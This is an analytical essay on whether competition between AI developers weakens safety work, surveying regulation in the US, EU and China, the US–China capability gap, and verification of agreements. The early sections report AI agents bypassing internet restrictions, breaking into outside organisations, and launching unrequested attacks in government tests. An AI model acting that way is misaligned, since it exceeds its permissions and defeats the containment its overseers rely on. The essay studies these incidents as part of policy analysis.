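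Misconfiguration alone is weak evidence that competition weakens safety work. People misconfigure computers in every industry, including ones with no race, and a slow organisation with poor procedures would probably make the same mistakes. Haste is still a plausible contributor, because people probably make more of these errors when they are rushed, and a careful second check would catch many of them. Two rival companies had similar accidents within months of each other, which could be because they were racing or because both had recently built models capable of breaking into real systems.

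On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the wider pause that followed to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

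This case is harder to blame on simple neglect, because it came after the Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to halt some training and strengthen its controls. Containing these models may be difficult even for a company paying close attention, or OpenAI may have restarted too soon because it was under pressure not to wait. The dates are consistent with both explanations, and only the company's internal reasons for restarting could distinguish between them.

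There is better evidence for the role of the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This more than fourfold rise suggests that the danger of an escape can grow quickly even if the quality of containment stays the same.

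Competition may still have contributed to the incidents. A hurried company might train a model in a way that makes it more willing to exceed its instructions, and might then put off fixing the problem. The company may also reach dangerous capabilities before its security staff are ready for them. Haste and new capability can therefore both contribute to the same incident. But new capability would explain the incidents even if every developer had taken its time.

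### How far the causal claim stands up

There is good evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety rules that require less of them when their rivals are careless or close behind, which is clear from the rules themselves without inferring the companies' motives.

The evidence is weaker for safety work itself than for promises about it. Competition more likely than not shortened OpenAI's testing, since eight sources is a substantial number and the motive they gave is plausible. But the reports cover one company in one period, and the greater efficiency OpenAI claims could explain part of the change. The experiment adds a reason to expect rivals to copy each other's risks, though its effects were small and its players had little to lose. The 2026 incidents show that developers' containment was inadequate, but they add very little evidence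 about rivalry, because they would look much the same whether the cause was a race, inexperience or an unusually hard technical problem.

The evidence lacks a comparison between developers that face strong and weak competitive pressure but are otherwise alike. Nobody can run that experiment on whole companies, but the companies' existing records would come close. For each major model, a developer knows when testers first got access, when managers originally planned to launch, how many problems remained open at launch, and what competitors released in the meantime. If testing periods regularly shrank in the weeks after a rival's surprise launch, but not for models without a close competitor, the case for premise 3 would be much stronger. If they shrank at the same rate with or without a close competitor, the more likely cause would be better tools or impatient customers.

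Such records would also have to cover the quality of the safety work, because a company can spend longer on testing yet learn less from it. They should include delayed and cancelled launches too, because counting only released models would miss cases where a developer felt competitive pressure and resisted it.

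## Why regulation has stayed light

OpenAI and Anthropic can loosen their safety rules when rivals are careless or close behind, because they set those rules themselves, but a law would take that choice away. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, federal officials have spent nearly two years removing AI rules and trying to stop the states from adding new ones. According to Premise 4, the reason is fear of losing the race. But lobbying, slow legislatures and doubt about the danger could also keep regulation light, and an agreement with China would not fix any of those.

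### Federal policy since January 2025

President Trump inherited a mild federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, but it set no limit on the speed of development. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which set out a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July, his AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back. It also called for a government testing centre to examine frontier models for national security risks, though the centre had no power to stop a release.

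By then, the states were writing their own laws. The administration and its allies in Congress tried to block them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers most of the attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
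| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, which the state replaced before any court ruled |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
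| June to November 2026 | A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a three-year block on some new state duties for developers | One of its two sponsors was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive |

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can, but it has not. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

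Federal pressure may still work without that legal power. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices and, in EPIC's words, drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law after objections within the state.

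The Trump administration has not always favoured leaving developers alone. In June 2026 it proposed a system for vetting models, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. The same month, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set federal agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days for strengthening their cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

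After AI agents broke into outside organisations that summer, officials turned to existing laws. The FTC opened an investigation into several leading developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so any penalty would have to come from another agency under an existing law.

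Trump's position in November was unclear. On the 9th, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) suggested that it had shifted somewhat. Ten days later, he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". The second version would still allow for American rules. Either way, he had spent the autumn promoting a voluntary accord with six companies and had not backed a binding limit on development.

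### The reasons officials give

Trump gave his main reason for keeping regulation light on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he gave a second reason in the same conversation, saying that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said this two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

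Other officials worry that regulation could harm the industry itself. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, promised to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers, to give the public confidence in them. Otherwise, he said, the country might get "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

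Only the first of these reasons is the fear in premise 4. An enforceable agreement with China might satisfy an official who worries about falling behind, but not one who thinks the danger is imaginary or that Congress would write a bad law. Trump also showed little interest in such an agreement. Before his September summit with President Xi Jinping, he ruled out any move towards guardrails: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." If he was right about China, then fear that Beijing would cheat can't fully explain why he didn't ask for more. (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) carries the remark.)

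Voters don't seem to be the reason regulation has stayed light. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an important priority for the government. The survey doesn't show which rules respondents would accept, or what they would give up to get them.

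### Does removing safeguards buy security?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Each government that relaxes its rules gives the others a reason to relax theirs, and all of them end up exposed to poorly tested systems. He sees a narrower version in China. Regulators there dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) before finalizing the rules in July 2023, but they kept strict control over content.

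Sacrificing safety for a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules cause a serious delay, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false.

His evidence against a lasting lead is good, though it is now old. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models that both score near the maximum will have similar scores even if one is much more capable.

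Rapid catching up also weakens the case for one country regulating alone. If rivals can match a country's advances within months, it gains little from rushing, but it also can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long by holding back its own developers. Abiri concedes that a one-year lead might be worth the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage. A runaway research loop could bring one by turning a six-month lead into an enormous one. His first argument is therefore weakest in the situation that people who fear a decisive point have in mind.

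The evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. Firms that tried out new products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator got authorisation 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for a new drug from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave it more money and fixed deadlines. This is a good argument for funding regulators properly, but ten months is still a long time in a market where the leading AI model changes every few months. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

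Abiri uses an example from China to show that the country does regulate AI, but the example also shows that regulation can delay a product. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork, so the delay may have happened largely because the process was new.

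Another problem with using Abiri's argument to support pacing is that safety rules won't slow the race if they cause no delay. Similarly, in Gan's model, audits without a speed limit made companies go faster. Someone who thinks safety researchers need another year has to defend rules that cause delay, and admit that they do.

On the third assumption, Abiri asks whether fewer rules would make a country safer when it comes to misinformation and cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AGI. His strongest point is that many available defences depend on somebody having the power to require them. A company that sells synthetic DNA, for example, has little commercial reason to screen its customers' orders if its competitors don't. One of his examples is wrong, however. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked within days. Meta published those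 weights itself, and the news report Abiri cites is about the leak of its first Llama model in March 2023.

The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence than anything Abiri had in 2025 for his central claim that a country can stay ahead in AI and become less safe. The attack needed no foreign enemy, and America's lead over China didn't prevent it. However, it doesn't show that a particular law would have stopped the agents, and Abiri underestimates what safeguards may cost.

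### Lobbying

AI companies helped make fear of China an argument against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, according to Abiri. Nine months later, Trump signed the order against state laws. The companies may have influenced him, but he was already promising to remove AI rules before they wrote, so the timing alone doesn't show how much difference they made.

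Lobbyists have had less success elsewhere. On 7 May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law called SB 5. It warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed the bill. The group had also lost the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate. Using its own assumptions, it estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster use of AI.

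The practical complaint that state laws can conflict deserves more weight. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, gives the example of state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A small company will find such conflicts harder to manage than Google will. But this is a better argument for uniform rules than for light ones, because a strict federal law would resolve the conflicts as well as a weak one.

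By September 2026 the largest developers were publicly asking for rules, and Vance described them as "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). The request made some officials suspicious. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. But a rule that covers only the few developers able to train the largest models would leave most small companies alone. OpenAI's opposition to mandatory audits in several states also suggests that developers don't welcome every rule that might keep competitors out.

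### Laws that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, while negotiating the rest. The Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

Congress has been slower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill on 4 June 2026, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles doubled between July and September, but by late November Trahan had published only a summary of a rewritten bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, supporters will have to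 reintroduce it.

Preemption can make this problem worse because it stops the states from acting while Congress catches up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the bill's three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Law can keep up with AI even when lawmaking is slow, if legislators set a general duty and let a regulator update the details. The EU did this when it allowed the Commission to change the computing threshold above which a model faces stricter rules. The regulator needs technical staff and legal powers. The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory powers, and only Congress can create a US federal regulator that has them.

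### Rules for harm that nobody has seen

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it wasn't based on evidence about where the technology was heading. Nobody could then point to a catastrophe that the bill would have prevented. A year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly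 requires developers to disclose what they are doing.

Disclosure is a sensible answer to the dilemma if lawmakers have time to learn from it and change course. A decisive point would take that time away, which makes earlier accidents that are small and repairable especially valuable. Several happened in the summer of 2026, yet Trump still spoke of the dangers as things that wouldn't happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation was unlikely until serious incidents occurred. Uncertainty was a good reason for caution about regulating in 2024, but it explains less of the inaction after the 2026 accidents.

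### What binds developers at the end of 2026

| Rule | Does it limit the speed of development? | Does it require testing? | Does it require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | No, but the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Yes, mainly to regulators |
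| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Only as far as the developer's own published safety framework does | Yes, including serious safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | Largely as in California | Yes, including incidents within 72 hours |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | No, but an assessment can delay a public release | Yes, a security assessment for many public services | Yes, a filing about the algorithm |
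| US federal law | No | No general duty | No general duty |

The EU rules are the strictest of these for frontier developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The delays that made headlines in July left these powers over general-purpose models in place. They came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, which postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

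California's SB 53 lets the state enforce companies' promises. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI's provision for relaxing its safeguards when a rival is careless would probably be lawful as long as the company disclosed it. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

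SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, relied on incentives. In its original form, state-approved private organisations would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could have skipped it. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who speak up.

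The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier AI development. Slaughter and May report more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. But of the 1,134 bills that the CCIA counted in 2025, only 131 became law, and many state AI laws deal with largely unrelated matters, such as hiring, chatbots or faked images.

"Little regulation" is therefore a fair description of US federal law on frontier models, but not of the EU's rules or China's controls on public services. US state laws fall in between, with real disclosure duties but few testing duties. The federal government also regulates heavily when it wants to slow China down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas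 data centres. That contrast supports premise 4, since it shows that the administration doesn't object to binding AI rules as such.

The rules place the fewest limits on work inside the companies, where two of the possible decisive points would begin. The EU's Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and China's measures apply only to services for the public. California goes further by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. But none of the rules in the table would require a developer to get permission before letting AI take over the training of its successors, the decision Kaplan described.

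## Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to China

A US law that required such permission would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but not leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If the Chinese companies carried on as before, they would overtake the American ones, and one of them would be the first to decide whether AI should train its own successors. The law would then have changed who took the risk without reducing it. The leading country would also have the most say over how companies build powerful AI and which armies and governments can use it.

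Some of the people who most want to slow down accept much of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow by more than that, Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. Anthropic says in a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028 that it wants democracies to have a commanding lead by then, partly because it thinks a neck-and-neck race would be destabilizing.

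The objection is strongest if AI research is about to become self-reinforcing, because a country that gave up its lead just before then might never regain it. But it also depends on Chinese developers keeping their present speed with less American work to learn from, and on the slowdown lasting longer than the American lead.

### How large the gap is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in late 2026 that Chinese models were about six to seven months behind American ones. It estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers had no American work to follow closely.

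The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The larger one builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

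Other estimates of the gap mostly fall between three and nine months. Mozilla put open-weight models, which anyone can download, three to six months behind the frontier in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that new restrictions could widen the gap to nine months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing China with the United States, although many Chinese models are open.

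Estimates of the American lead also depend on how models are dated. Epoch uses the public release date, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add two months to the American lead.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it is smallest just after a major Chinese release and largest just after an American one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* found that several Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones. By the time Tom's Hardware compared the two countries' models in the autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It is hard to tell from either comparison how many months behind the Chinese models were.

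### How Chinese developers keep up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy, and calls this "drafting". The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on an American model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

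Followers also save money because the leader has already found out what works. Suppose an American company pays a high price for a new set of practice tasks for its models. A few months later, the supplier may sell the same tasks to a Chinese company for a tenth of the price. Chinese companies can also catch up by stealing models or research secrets, or by gaining access to American chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports an IFP estimate that nearly a quarter of China's computing supply is rented overseas and another fifth comes from smuggled chips.

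Several of these channels narrowed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers recovered its models' hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before it added protections, and in less than 1% afterwards. These are the companies' own figures, and resellers in China offer a way around the safeguards by providing access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding ability, because customers still see the code it writes and many of the steps it takes. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

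The November rule on rented chips could have a larger effect on new models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the measures against distillation to slow updates in the near term, because developers use distilled data mainly to refine a model they have already built. Building the next flagship model takes large amounts of computing power, which the chip rule restricts. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

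ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models. Each tenth of this rented computing power that the rule blocks would set back China's computing power for frontier work by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would set it back by five or six months. But the rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend content, which could become a large loophole, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

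People familiar with the companies told Reuters that Zhipu had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. They also said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The sources are anonymous, and a late company has a motive to blame Washington. Even so, the reports suggest that China's speed depends partly on American decisions, contrary to the objection's premise that it is fixed.

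### If the US limited computing power or methods

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies face limits on their resources, such as caps on computing power or on how much AI they use in AI research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it.

One reason is that each step up in capability needs several times as much computing power as the one before. IFP's 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving American computing power would then shorten the lead by about three months, or a quarter.

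Another reason is that Chinese developers can copy only what American ones have already built. Suppose China is 7 months behind when it copies and would be 14 months behind if it worked alone. The table shows what happens if the United States stops or continues at half speed while China doesn't slow down.

| American pace | China draws level by copying | China would draw level by its own work alone |
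|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | After 7 months | After 14 months |
| Half speed | After 14 months | After 28 months |

In this simple model, a complete stop would erase the American lead in seven months. Chinese developers would then have nobody to copy, so they wouldn't pull ahead until the fourteenth month. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. At half speed, gaining one year would take two years, and China would draw level in that time but not overtake. Gaining two years would take four, and China would be well ahead by then.

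This calculation may overstate how long the United States would stay ahead, because a Chinese company with a copied model could use it to speed up its own research. A fixed cap would also erode the American lead further each year. If American computing power stood still while China's doubled annually, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years.

Limits on automated research are the hardest case because they would be most valuable just before a runaway loop, when letting someone else start one would also be most dangerous. A Chinese company that started a loop of automated research would have far fewer chips for experiments, but nobody knows whether that would stop the loop from running away.

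Some people reply that Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips with cleverer methods. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find better methods faster. American companies can run more experiments, and they also learn from the methods Chinese companies publish.

### If American companies held models back

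In the second scenario, American companies keep developing models at full speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January but holds it back for six months. A Chinese company normally matches the American company's models seven months after their release. How much of its lead the American company loses by waiting depends on how much the Chinese company needs access to the released model.

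| Case | American release | Chinese match | Months behind the finished model | Months behind the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 January | 1 August | 7 | 7 |
| Six-month delay, and the Chinese company loses six months | 1 July | 1 February | 13 | 7 |
| Six-month delay, and it loses three months | 1 July | 1 November | 10 | 4 |
| Six-month delay, and it loses nothing | 1 July | 1 August | 7 | 1 |

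If the Chinese company loses the full six months, customers still see a seven-month gap, while the American company's private lead nearly doubles. If the Chinese company loses no time, the private lead stays the same, but customers wait only a month for a Chinese equivalent.

The truth probably lies between these cases. Chinese companies can still learn from older American models, from papers and from people who change jobs. Holding back a finished model also gives others more reason to steal it. And the better American companies are at blocking distillation, the less a delayed release hurts Chinese companies, because they would have learned less from the model anyway. Blocking distillation therefore helps the American lead overall but weakens this argument for delay.

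Late releases would cost American companies revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would get all of it. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying release doesn't pace development. A delay would give testers more time to find ways that customers could misuse a model, but do nothing to stop companies from handing AI research over to AI.

### How much lead is enough

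Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down comfortably. Nobody had a clear answer. Several wanted tighter controls first, to widen the lead, and Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to regulate.

Part of the fear that China would take the lead comes from strengths that matter less to frontier AI than they seem to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it can't turn the extra power into computing. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is good evidence against a sudden Chinese surge during a slowdown of a year or so, though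 it won't reassure someone who thinks a runaway loop is close.

Many proposed safety rules would reduce America's lead over China only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) lists the main demands of the bills then under discussion, which included publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. It calls them "relatively cheap asks". This answers people who cite China as an argument against all regulation, but not those who object to a deliberate slowdown, which is meant to delay development.

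### What the race could do to both countries

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is a poor way for a country to make itself safe because it carries a "triple risk". Only one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Both the United States and China could lose control of the systems they build. The race could also start a war before either country had built superintelligence.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI gives leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might automate its launch decisions because it fears losing the chance to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for a similar reason. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and expect to win a war. Or one might fear that its rival would soon have AI able to find its submarines and mobile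 missiles, and strike before that happened. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could keep even a superintelligent system from finding these weapons, but a government in a crisis might not want to rely on that.

According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could create the competitor it was meant to beat. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and together with China. Falling behind is still a danger, and is one of the three risks they identify, but their argument means that a government can't treat racing as the cautious option.

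In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, accept the rivalry and propose a way to make it stable. They expect any state that comes close to dominating others through AI to face sabotage from its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this response, trying to dominate is no longer worthwhile.

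Analysts at RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, doubted that such attacks would reliably stop an AI project and feared that they could escalate. In a critique, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needs a clearer and earlier trigger for action. The trigger seems to be the plan's weakest point. A state can see a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion could begin with better software in existing data centres. Even METR, with Anthropic's internal data, couldn't measure the company's speed-up precisely. A foreign intelligence service would usually know much less, so it might act too late or attack a project that posed no such threat.

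Deterrence would also make accidents more dangerous. If governments expected covert sabotage, they could mistake an escaped AI agent for the first step of an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if a case like OpenAI's break-ins involved the US and China, it was unclear how either would convince the other that it wasn't deliberate.

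### What the two governments have done

Amodei's September essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. Chinese officials called such talk "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. They were responding to what he wrote about China, and their response doesn't settle whether China would slow down if the United States did.

The two governments were already talking by then. After a summit in Beijing in May, both said they would start an official dialogue on AI, and Bessent said they would work to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first exchange took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to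 Washington, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". The two countries committed to exchanging views and reporting incidents, but the commitments don't limit what either may build.

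After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes.

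Trump then spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). This was a real change from September, when he had ruled out any move in that direction. But he also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent described military limits and the race for better AI as two separate matters. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

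The incident channel is the most practical result so far, although the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would need technical staff to handle the reports. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, also calls for deadlines and consequences for failing to report. In the United States, only state laws so far require developers to report incidents.

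### What it would take to verify an agreement

Each side would want to know that the other was keeping an agreement to slow down, and that would take much more than a hotline. A limit on computing power is probably the best place to start because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to know how many chips each country has and where they are. They would also have to check how the chips are being used, since a data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with the same equipment.

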